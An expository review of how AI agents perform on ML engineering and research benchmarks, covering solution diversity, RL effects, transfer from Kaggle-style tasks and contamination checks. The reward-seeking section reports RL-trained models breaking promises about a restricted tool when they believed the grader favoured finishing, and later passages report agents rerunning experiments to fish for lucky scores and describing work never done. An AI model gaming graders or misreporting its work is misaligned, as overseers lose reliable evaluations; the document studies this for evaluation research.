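When OpenAI's o3 ran in the AIDE harness, 70% of its drafts used either boosted trees or convolutional neural networks, the older standard for images. Two models, LightGBM and EfficientNet, made up 43% of the drafts. When o3 ran in a version of the AIRA harness, it took nine models to reach 43%. Much of the apparent preference for stock recipes therefore came from the harness.

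Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy:

entropy = −Σ (share of each approach × log₂ of that share)

Entropy is 0 when all five drafts use boosted trees, about 0.97 when three use trees and two use neural networks, and about 2.32 when all five use different approaches. Agents whose drafts had higher entropy tended to win more medals. But the agents fell into two clusters, with o3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models well ahead of the other three, so general ability could explain both the variety of their drafts and their medals.

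A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Researchers ran DeepSeek R1 in two versions of AIRA on MLE-bench Lite, ten times per competition, and then changed the prompt to ask for similar ideas instead of varied ones. The share of competitions in which the first five drafts used at most two approaches rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell by 6.9 points in one version and 8.4 in the other.

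About half of that fall came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The low-variety agents kept trying to use T5, a language model, and running out of time. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had alternatives. Variety therefore helped partly by raising the chance that at least one approach would run successfully. If each approach has a 70% chance, an agent with two independent approaches has a 91% chance that at least one will succeed.

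The new prompt also dropped an instruction to make later drafts more complex, so lower variety may not explain the whole fall. The measure also covers only the type of model. An agent could try five architectures without looking at the data, or investigate the data thoroughly and then sensibly choose boosted trees.

### A simple search that nearly won

Variety seemed to matter much less in *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 18 research tasks, such as improving a method for privacy or for making a model forget data. Each agent starts with working code and has 100 steps to improve it. Zou and colleagues compared six search strategies, all using GPT-5.4 and the same code editor.

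The simplest of the six strategies, Autoresearch, makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the validation score improves. It improved the score by an average of 0.192, on a scale where 1 is the metric's full range. The best strategy, a much more complex tree search, averaged 0.193. Across 324 runs, the correlation between improvement and the variety of solutions an agent tried was only 0.012.

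This is weaker evidence against variety than it looks. The correlation pools tasks with very different scope for improvement, from about 0.01 on one to about 0.9 on another, and those differences could hide a relationship within each task. Unlike in MLE-bench, the agents also start with working code, so they have less need of variety to avoid producing nothing.

Autoresearch came first on tasks where small changes often helped, but sixth of seven agents on tasks where they rarely did. The highest average, 0.208, went to a new agent from Zou and colleagues, which searches greedily until progress stalls and then develops several alternatives. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, warns that the margins between leading agents are small compared with the variation between runs, so the near-tie is more trustworthy than the exact ranking.

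### Was it RL, the base model or the harness?

The studies of agents on MLE-bench and FML-bench changed the harness, the prompt or the search strategy, but none compared a model before and after RL. They therefore can't show that competition-style training caused an agent's tendency to use boosted trees. The base model may have learned it from Kaggle solutions on the web.

The same problem affects comparisons of finished models. d'Aliberti and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to solve 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each. Every answer was correct, but the model averaged only 1.16 different solutions per problem. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that lack of variety came from RL without an earlier copy of the model to compare.

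*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of training on research work. The researchers used RL to train Qwen3-30B to propose ideas for improving language model training. A separate system, which they didn't train, turned each idea into code and ran it. The average reward rose but the best result didn't improve, and the model converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement.

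The system that ran the ideas probably contributed to this. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same experiment, says that an idea earned zero if its code failed. Suppose a simple idea reaches 50% accuracy and its code runs 90% of the time, while a complex one reaches 65% but its code runs only 40% of the time. Their average rewards are 0.45 and 0.26, so RL favours the simple idea. If the complex idea's code also ran 90% of the time, its average reward would be 0.585 and RL would favour it. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) reports that the proposed next step was a better system for carrying out complex ideas.

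Si and colleagues also tried evolutionary search, which feeds earlier results back into the prompt without changing the model's weights. On one task, training a small model to do mathematics, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly higher than the best student's result in a Stanford class. But the search used stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from RL.

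The table shows what each study can separate.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Model before and after RL | Problems and prompts | RL, on short problems |
| d'Aliberti and colleagues, small models | Model before and after RL | Problems and grader | RL, on short problems |
| Si and colleagues, RL experiment | Idea-writing model during RL | System that runs the ideas | RL combined with that system's limits |
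| Audran-Reiss and colleagues | Harness or prompt | Underlying model | Harness or prompt |
| Zou and colleagues | Search strategy | Underlying model and code editor | Search strategy |

Narrowing isn't inevitable in ML engineering either. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that suggests ideas to a coding agent. On 51 held-out MLE-bench tasks, training the model with RL raised the average normalised score over three runs from 53.2 to 58.4, and the best of three rose even more, from 56.6 to 63.1. However, three attempts are too few to rule out the narrowing seen in mathematics, which appeared only with tens or hundreds of attempts.

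An experiment could separate the causes with fairly little compute. Researchers could take one model before and after competition-style RL, put both copies in two harnesses, and collect many first drafts for the same unseen competitions. They could count the recipes without running the code, and would need full runs only to find out whether any loss of variety affected the scores.

### When the default is the right answer

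Starting with a strong default is often good engineering. Boosted trees train quickly and are hard to beat on many tabular datasets, so a sensible engineer may well try them first. If RL teaches a model to reach a solid solution in the first hour, the model has learned something useful. The success of Autoresearch also suggests that patiently improving one working solution can be better than collecting clever alternatives.

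Sometimes the default can't solve the problem and the agent doesn't try anything else, as happened with T5. It is worse when the default only appears to succeed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. It could get an excellent cross-validation score on scans from the same hospitals, then might fail at a new one. To notice the problem, an engineer would have to ask where the scans came from.

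Counting the stock recipes an agent uses can't show whether it investigates, because that depends on how it responds to evidence. An evaluator could build pairs of tasks that look alike, one sound and one with a hidden flaw, such as scans of the same patient in both the training and validation data. An agent that investigates should keep its default approach on the sound task and change it on the flawed one. Faraday's repeated experiments and rejected shortcuts suggest that training may be able to encourage this behavior if the grader checks for it.

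### Learning to please the grader

RL may also teach models to work out what the grader rewards and do that, a habit that would transfer much more widely than any recipe. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grader. A model can learn a narrow hack, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader at all. A reward-seeking model can also behave well, as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

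To measure it, the researchers changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while another authority, such as the user, preferred ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how the copies then wrote code:

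grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. As a check, the researchers measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

They then tested copies of o3 saved at different stages of an RL run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded had far more effect on whether the late version kept its promise than on whether the early version did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief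 Updates* (2026), the full paper, reports that late versions broke such promises when they believed the grader valued finishing the task over honesty.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and didn't find the effect. This was a small course project on one model, but it is a reason not to assume that all RL has the same result.

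Researchers are also trying to work out when such habits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, in order to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a mathematical toy model, that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

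A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 1,000 updates and spreads them evenly over ten kinds of environment. A trick that works in only one kind is reinforced in at most 100 updates, or at most ten if there are 100 kinds. A habit that helps in every kind can be reinforced in all 1,000 updates in both cases.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a simulation with GRPO to show that traits become more common if they tend to accompany high-quality actions, even when the grader doesn't reward the traits directly.

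The usual remedy for stock recipes is to train on more varied tasks, but this may also encourage reward-seeking. Variety should also favour good general habits, such as reading instructions closely and checking results. A higher score on unseen tasks may not show which the model has learned, because good habits and skill at guessing what a grader wants could both raise it. No published study has measured reward-seeking in a model before and after RL on ML engineering tasks. Researchers could adapt the method used on o3 by teaching one copy of an agent that graders reward only the leaderboard score and another that they reward sound validation, then testing whether only the second copy checks its data for leaks.

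## How much real ML engineering looks like a Kaggle competition?

A developer could argue that training on Kaggle-style tasks prepares a model for ML engineering, because engineers spend most of their time improving a metric on a given dataset, and Kaggle entrants do the same.

Researchers tend to state only parts of this argument. Chan and colleagues write that the competitions in MLE-bench reflect "day-to-day skills that ML engineers use in frontier labs", the companies building the most advanced AI. *KompeteAI* (2025), a paper about a system that builds machine learning programs automatically, describes the benchmark's competitive setup as one that "closely mirrors practical deployments". Both claims are about a test, and concluding that practising on such tasks prepares a model for the rest of the work requires a further step.

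Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks. The best agents now win medals in more than 70% of the benchmark's competitions, so researchers can test that claim.

### What the organiser has already done

Kaggle competitions do contain real work. Organisations put up an average of about $26,000 in prizes for each of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench, which include problems such as predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade. At least two ML engineers from leading AI companies screened each competition for relevance. To do well, an agent has to prepare large datasets, manage long training scripts and work out why a model performs badly, all of which engineers do.

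By the time anyone enters a Kaggle competition, someone has already decided that the problem is worth solving, collected the data and chosen the metric, which is much of the job. Chan and colleagues excluded competitions run by Kaggle's users, which left 586. From these they kept only competitions with a clear description, a metric they could compute themselves, an answer that fits in a spreadsheet file, and training and test data from the same distribution. These rules are sensible for a test because they make grading reliable, but they also rule out jobs where the difficulty lies in a vague request, missing data or conditions that have changed since the data was collected. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that in real AI research, finding the dataset and the metric is often part of the problem.

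*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. The table roughly compares those categories with a typical competition to show how much of the work competitions leave out.

| Category | What a competition contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | How to spend the time available | Choosing the problem, and whether to drop it |
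| Design | Features, type of model, validation method | Choosing the metric, and planning experiments that explain something |
| Build | Cleaning the data, writing training code | Collecting data, and working in a large shared codebase |
| Run | Training and tuning on one machine | Training runs on large clusters, and serving a model to users |
| Analyse | Comparing scores, finding bugs | Explaining a result, and noticing when a deployed model fails |
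| Communicate | A file of predictions | Reporting findings and persuading colleagues |

Competitions cover a good part of this table's middle rows but very little of the top and bottom rows. How much that matters depends on where the ML engineer works.

### A hospital model that passed its tests

In an ordinary company, an engineer may want to predict which customers will leave or which machines will break. Once someone has defined the problem and assembled the data, the modelling can look a lot like a Kaggle competition, and practice on competitions should help. Difficulties often arise before or after the modelling.

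*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool from the medical software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool seemed accurate when the company validated it but did far worse in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the model was partly detecting that a doctor had already noticed the problem.

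A hidden test set from the same records wouldn't have caught this, just as it wouldn't have caught the problem with the pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals. In a competition, an agent that used the antibiotics column would have climbed the leaderboard, but an engineer at the hospital would have needed to ask when staff filled in that column. One case can't show how often such failures happen, but it does show that an engineer can do the competition part of the job well, by the competition's standard, and still deliver something useless.

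### What researchers at AI companies do

Some frontier AI research has no metric, while some has an unusually clear one, such as how quickly a small language model can reach a target level of performance. Agents have already beaten human experts at that kind of problem.

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work. They spent a lot of their time writing and debugging code and relatively little on high-level planning. Some of their descriptions suggested that agents able to pass the engineering tests he showed them could automate half their working hours. Six of the eight expected such agents to automate a significant part of AI research, but the other two objected that research depends on harder, more open-ended tasks.

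This supports the claim that engineering takes up much of the working day, but not that the engineering resembles Kaggle. The tests Owen showed them involved writing a more efficient component for a language model and fixing a bug in GPU code, and neither task involves a dataset with a hidden test set.

The time a task takes is also a poor measure of its importance. Owen's interviewees considered planning crucial to a project's productivity even though it took little time. If half of a researcher's work is engineering and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole job takes 55% as long, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. The half that AI didn't speed up then takes 91% of the researcher's time. So the better training on engineering tasks works, the less of the researcher's time goes to work that resembles those tasks.

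OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) makes a similar point about the company's own staff. It sorts the output of OpenAI's internal coding agents using Epoch AI's categories. In January, most of that output was research and infrastructure code. By August, agents were doing much more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. These figures cover only the work researchers hand over to agents, so they don't show how researchers spend their own time. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, and they stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

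Agents can also be good at work that competitions leave out. According to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. Neither is a Kaggle-style task, so the rate at which agents win Kaggle medals would have been a poor guide to either result.

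A failed experiment can also waste more compute in real research than in a competition. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered a scenario in which AI increases the thinking devoted to their research 900-fold. They thought computing power for experiments would likely become a bottleneck. An agent in a competition can often try another model using little compute and see whether its validation score goes up. A researcher with the budget for only a few large runs has to decide which ones are worth the money, and competitions give little practice at that.

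### Keeping the score but hiding the method

Several recent tests keep a fixed metric but take away the known solution. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built one, *ResearchGym*, from five papers that leading AI conferences highlighted in 2025. They used a language model to filter 1,387 candidates for public code, an objective measure of success and modest hardware needs, then chose the five by hand. The topics include training a model on new categories without losing the old ones, and splitting materials science texts into tokens.

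The agent gets each paper's code with the new method removed, but with the data, the evaluation script and the older methods that the paper improved on left in place. It has to come up with its own method, test it and beat the strongest of the older ones. It can run the grader at any time. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, mostly the same problem on different datasets, and each task has one main sub-task.

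An agent using GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It produced valid results for only 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average, and it beat the strongest older method on the main sub-task in one of 15 attempts. In that attempt, its average over the task's two measures was 7% above the older method's, because a large lead on one measure outweighed a worse result on the other.

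To test whether the agent lacked good ideas or couldn't carry them out, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave it a short description of the published method. On the materials task, the agent reached 83% of the published result with this hint, up from 49% in its best attempt without it, but still scored below the older methods. On a reinforcement learning task, the agent understood the idea and planned it correctly, but its program never generated the artificial data the method needed. The researchers conclude that execution was a bigger obstacle than ideas. That seems right for GPT-5, although they ran the hinted version only about once per task.

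The agents' ideas also varied little. In more than 20 runs on the task about learning new categories, every agent combined the same efficient fine-tuning method with a penalty for changing important weights, and gave the result a new name. The combination resembles the stock recipes that agents use on Kaggle competitions, and the older methods in the starting code may have encouraged it.

GPT-5 is several generations old, but a harder test of newer models had a similar result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The technique came from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the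 paper's improvement, adjusted for how much its method slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better number by luck, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

GPT-6 Astra's training data probably included the paper, and the model rebuilt part of the technique without mentioning the source. It scored higher than the other models but still fell short of the paper's result. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text.

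These tests have a metric, a grader and a time limit, like a Kaggle competition. The main difference is that the starting point is already close to the best that human researchers had achieved, so a standard solution gets no credit, whereas in most Kaggle competitions an agent can score well by carrying one out well.

### Leaving the question open

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also removed the metric. It took its research questions from two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet public. One was about controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and plenty of computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The original papers' authors then reviewed the results.

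The agent ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken machines. It needed human help with only one technical fault, a bug in the harness, although nine of eleven collaborators had expected before the experiment that it would get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Most of the failures were due to poor judgement. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other, it tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agent added caveats instead of changing direction.

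Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The harness may also have contributed to the failures. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news report, cites an outside expert who thinks a stricter harness would fix some of the problems. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the same failures appeared.

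Larger tests had similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports on nine agents that each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, in fields from plasma physics to machine learning. Scientists at US national laboratories had listed the conditions each follow-up had to meet. None of the 135 submissions met all of its conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that five models fell below the target on 25 machine learning problems that required them to devise their own experiments and metrics.

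### Do engineering scores predict research results?

Some direct evidence suggests that benchmark scores don't predict performance on other ML tasks well. Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested ML-Master, which held the top score on MLE-bench at the time, and it did so poorly that they moved its results to an appendix. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest medal rate in Du and colleagues' comparison on MLE-bench Lite, and Fable 5 scored highest among the agents on PostTrainBench. Neither came close to matching the paper in Owen and Bye's test.

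So an agent can be excellent at scored engineering and poor at research. The reverse seems much less likely, because an agent that can't get its experiments to run won't discover anything. Many of GPT-5's failures on ResearchGym were engineering failures like this. In one run, it launched three training jobs, saw empty logs, assumed that the jobs had failed and cancelled them after 52 minutes. In Kirgis and colleagues' later experiment, the engineering mostly worked, and the remaining problems were ones that a competition rarely exposes.

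This makes Chan and colleagues' 2024 prediction half right. Models that do very well on MLE-bench can now carry out most of the steps in an open-ended project, but they don't reliably choose the right ones.

None of these studies compared enough models to calculate a correlation. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, since newer models tend to be better at everything. It would be more useful to test one model on ResearchGym before and after training it on competitions, with and without the hints. If the model improved only with the hints, the training taught it to carry out ideas, but if it also improved without them, the training probably taught it something about finding ideas.

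### Can more of research be given a score?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". Success on a verifiable task, such as a Kaggle competition, is easy to check. They note that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, and they plan to run open-ended tests regularly. If they are right, a developer that trains and tests on competitions will see fast progress on verifiable tasks rather than on the open-ended ones where AI lags.

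There is good evidence for a gap but weaker evidence that it is growing. Progress on verifiable tasks such as those in MLE-bench has been fast, but the rejected papers come from a single point in time, and showing a trend would take at least one more measurement. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have, so performance on research may be rising too, from a lower base.

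"Open-ended" also covers several different difficulties. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), which comes from the same research effort as the rejected papers, describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where some login details were. The task was messy and had no simple grader, but everyone agrees on what counts as finished. The agents struggled much more when they had to decide whether a question had been answered well enough.

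The opposing view is that researchers can turn much of this work into scored tasks. Owen and Bye's test and ResearchGym already do this for inventing a method, and Welleck's lists of conditions do it for projects with no reference answer. Kirgis and colleagues write that a reliable judge of research quality could drive quick progress through RL, and their AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws that the human experts found. For example, an expert and an AI reviewer both complained that the personality traits in one paper seemed hand-picked.

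It is too early to say that such a judge exists. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The AI reviewers also buried the most serious flaws among minor ones, and the most lenient of them recommended accepting early drafts. A fair trial would test whether the judge can tell strong unpublished papers from weak ones.

Cost and delay are further obstacles. With a method like GRPO, eight attempts at one of Kirgis and colleagues' questions would need a $24,000 budget for model use alone, and the reward would arrive after six days. Shorter projects would be cheaper but would give agents less practice at abandoning a bad approach halfway through.

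Overcoming these problems would justify building research environments, but it would not make Kaggle competitions a substitute for them. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at frontier companies comes from open-ended research and how much from steadily improving well-defined metrics. The more that comes from open-ended research, the more developers need research environments. If most progress comes from improving metrics, competition-style training covers more of the important work than the rejected papers suggest.

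## How can the closeness of training environments to a test be measured?

Developers often support a claim of transfer by reporting that their training tasks share little text with the test. This is useful evidence, but two tasks with completely different wording can require almost the same program.

One such pair is iWildCam, an MLE-bench competition about identifying animals in photographs, and the road-damage task that Zhou and colleagues generated from it with SandMLE. The pair is a good check on the measures because the origin of the road-damage task is known.

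### Shared word sequences

The crudest measure is whether the training data and the test share runs of words. A program cuts each test item into overlapping sequences of, say, eight tokens, stores them in an index, and checks every eight-token sequence in the training data against it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes using a scan like this to compare all the models' training data with 208 benchmarks. Scanning a few hundred task descriptions would take seconds.

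The scan's main weakness is that it misses reworded test items. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that it won't find paraphrases or translations. Searching for longer shared sequences produces fewer chance matches but misses more contamination. *Tmax* (2026), which describes RL for command-line agents, reports no shared 13-token sequences between its task descriptions and those of Terminal-Bench 2.0. But Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, found that for almost all of the 13 benchmarks they studied, searching for sequences longer than eight tokens missed contamination that mattered.

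The SandMLE pair would pass easily. Summarized in one sentence each, the tasks are "Identify the animal species in each camera-trap photograph" and "Rate the road damage in each frame of dashcam video". The longest run of words these summaries share is "in each". The full descriptions might share longer phrases about file formats, but those would reveal little about the problem.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much such filters miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", items that would teach a model enough to solve a particular test item, and ran the standard filters on the duplicates they found. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and 0.6% of the duplicates of problems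 from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

### Similarity of meaning

An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for their magnitudes. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated lists score about 0.

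Word counts can stand in for an embedding to show the arithmetic. The animal sentence has eight different words, the road sentence has ten, and they share only three ("the", "in" and "each"), so their similarity is 3 ÷ √(8 × 10), or about 0.34. A real embedding would also reflect that both tasks involve classifying images, but animals and roads are different subjects, so a middling score seems likely.

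Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight H100 processors, or roughly 384 GPU-hours. Embedding a set of task descriptions would take almost no compute. Most of the effort goes into checking the matches. Among the pairs Spiesberger and colleagues checked, almost none of the least similar were duplicates, compared with 60–85% of those with similarity scores above 0.8.

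A high similarity score does not always mean that training material was copied from the test. *From Amateur to Master* (2025), which generated study material for language models, reports that its matches above 0.9 only covered topics that anyone learning the subject would meet. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) treats everything from 0.75 to 0.95 as a possible paraphrase. Embedding models also distribute scores differently, so a cutoff that works for one may be wrong for another.

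Some developers therefore combine methods. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 12 groups of benchmarks. No task shared a 13-token sequence with a benchmark. A looser search flagged 190 pairs, and a review of their meaning found no contamination. Combining these methods is much better than word matching alone, but it still compares only the task descriptions.

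### Matching the structure

An evaluator can list features of any two tasks, such as the type of data and the number of classes, as SandMLE did with the animal competition, and count how many they share. This takes a few minutes per task, or less if a language model lists the features.

| Feature | Animals | Road damage | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Images | Images | Yes |
| Aim | Assign each image to a class | Assign each image to a class | Yes |
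| Classes | 23, with a few very common | Same class structure | Yes |
| Metric | Macro F1 | Macro F1 | Yes |
| Output | Spreadsheet file of labels | Spreadsheet file of labels | Yes |
| Target | Medal thresholds | Medal thresholds | Yes |
| Size | 196,157 training images | 147 images in total | No |
| Time limit | 24 hours | 20 steps, with up to 90 seconds for each program | No |

Macro F1 averages the score for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. An agent that has learned to give extra weight to rare classes could use that technique on both tasks.

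Six of the eight features match, but many other Kaggle image competitions would match on four or five, so the count means little until the evaluator compares it with the count for a typical pair. Giving every feature equal weight is also arbitrary. A table like this also misses whatever makes a particular problem hard, such as the motion blur in the road images.

### Sharing a harness or a grader

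An evaluator can also compare the training environments with the test on their tools, command and result formats, stopping rules and graders. This is quick if the documentation is public.

Sharing a test's harness can matter more than sharing its subject. *Orchard* (2026), which presents a framework for training agents, reports that coding models solved 53.5–57.9% of tasks in the harness they had trained in, but only 19.0–28.0% in a different one. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes three ways a model can become dependent on its harness. The model may rely on one command format, on the order in which the harness presents earlier steps, or on the harness's prompts about when to reflect and when to stop.

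The effect isn't always so large. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised coding benchmark, found that changing the harness affected cost more than accuracy for open-weight models. So a shared harness is a reason to test whether a gain depends on the harness, but it doesn't prove that it does.

The closeness of the SandMLE pair also depends on the scaffold used in the test. The road task ran in ReAct, so it is closer to the animal competition run in ReAct than to the same competition run in AIDE. The graders work in much the same way in either case.

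### Tracing where a task came from

Provenance, the record of what a task was derived from, is the clearest warning about the SandMLE pair, because the road task was derived directly from a test item.

Reconstructing a lost record of where training items came from is laborious. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did it for 1.45 million RL training items, mostly mathematics problems, in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*. They read 30 to 50 items from each dataset by hand to learn how to strip away its formatting. A program then matched identical questions and sorted them by date to find where each first appeared. For questions without an exact match, they used embeddings to suggest a source, which they checked by hand.

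More than 99.7% of the items came from 20 original sources. Comparing the items with 14 mathematics benchmarks revealed 36,148 leaked test questions, many of which differed from the benchmark versions only in formatting.

A record of which datasets were built from which others can replace much of the scanning for contamination. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) points out that contamination passes from a dataset to everything built on it, so a curator can find the problem at its source.

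Ancestry doesn't show how similar an environment is to its source, though, because a descendant may be a light rewording or have little in common with the original. Zhou and colleagues tested their models on competitions other than those their environments were derived from, so their results can't show whether training on a descendant helps with its source.

### Keeping the problem and changing the format

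The most demanding way to measure closeness is to observe how the model behaves when given the same problem in a format it hasn't practised. For iWildCam, the evaluator could keep the photographs and the metric but ask for a working image-labelling service instead of a spreadsheet.

The new format may be harder for any model, so the test needs a copy from before the training:

format dependence = gain in the familiar format − gain in the changed format

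If training raises the medal rate by 15 points in the usual format and by 5 in the new one, 10 of the 15 points depend on the format. One such test removed the answer choices from MMLU questions.

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, varied the harness but kept the coding problems and hidden tests the same. They trained Qwen3-8B on recorded attempts from four coding harnesses, then tested it in those four and in a fifth it hadn't seen. Their better training method raised the success rate by an average of 0.77 points in the four familiar harnesses and by 0.13 points in the new one.

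Neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero, although the pattern looks like format dependence. The choice of harness had a far larger effect. Averaged over the models, success ranged from 2.1% in one familiar harness to 9.3% in another. An evaluator who tested a model in one harness before training and in another afterward could easily mistake that difference for learning.

This kind of test takes a lot of compute for Kaggle-style tasks. Running two copies of a model on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, in two formats, three times each, with 12 hours per attempt, would take about 3,200 machine-hours. This kind of test also can't show which training tasks caused the dependence.

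### 555 generated research tasks

*ML-AutoResearch* reports one of the more careful overlap checks in this field, but it also illustrates what such a check can miss.

The researchers had GPT-5 propose 1,000 machine learning topics, match them to public datasets, and write a starter program and a grader for each. After automatic debugging, 555 tasks worked. GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 17,000 of the better attempts. The Qwen3 models learned by imitation rather than RL, so the results don't show what RL on the same tasks would do.

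The trained models improved on three benchmarks. On MLGym, the summary score rose by 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9% for the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. On MLAgentBench, a set of machine learning problems with its own graders, the 14-billion-parameter model's normalised score rose from 0.13 to 0.42. On AutoResearch, where an agent adjusts the training of a small language model, the trained models did about 5% better than the baselines.

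The researchers compared the names and descriptions of the 555 tasks with those in MLGym and MLAgentBench and found no shared eight-word sequences. The average cosine similarity was below 0.30. Only six tasks, which supplied less than 0.9% of the training material, scored above 0.60 against any test task, and none scored above 0.70. Spiesberger and colleagues used the same embedding model, and most of the duplicates they found among the top matches would probably have scored higher than these six tasks. The low scores are therefore fairly good evidence that the training set contains few reworded copies of the test tasks, although a scale based on coding problems may not suit descriptions of research tasks.

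The check didn't cover AutoResearch or the datasets behind the tasks. The prompt used to generate tasks with GPT-5 included CIFAR-10 (small labelled photographs) and IMDb (film reviews) among its examples. CIFAR-10 is in both MLGym and MLAgentBench, and IMDb is in MLAgentBench. These two datasets account for about 70% of the trained 14-billion-parameter model's total score on MLAgentBench. GPT-5 may not have used either one in the final tasks, but comparing dataset names would have shown within minutes whether it did.

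The harness is much closer to the test than the task text is. The researchers generated the tasks for MLGym's interface and ran them inside it, so the models practised with the same commands, submission types and aim of beating a starter program. They acknowledge that familiarity with this format may have contributed to the gains.

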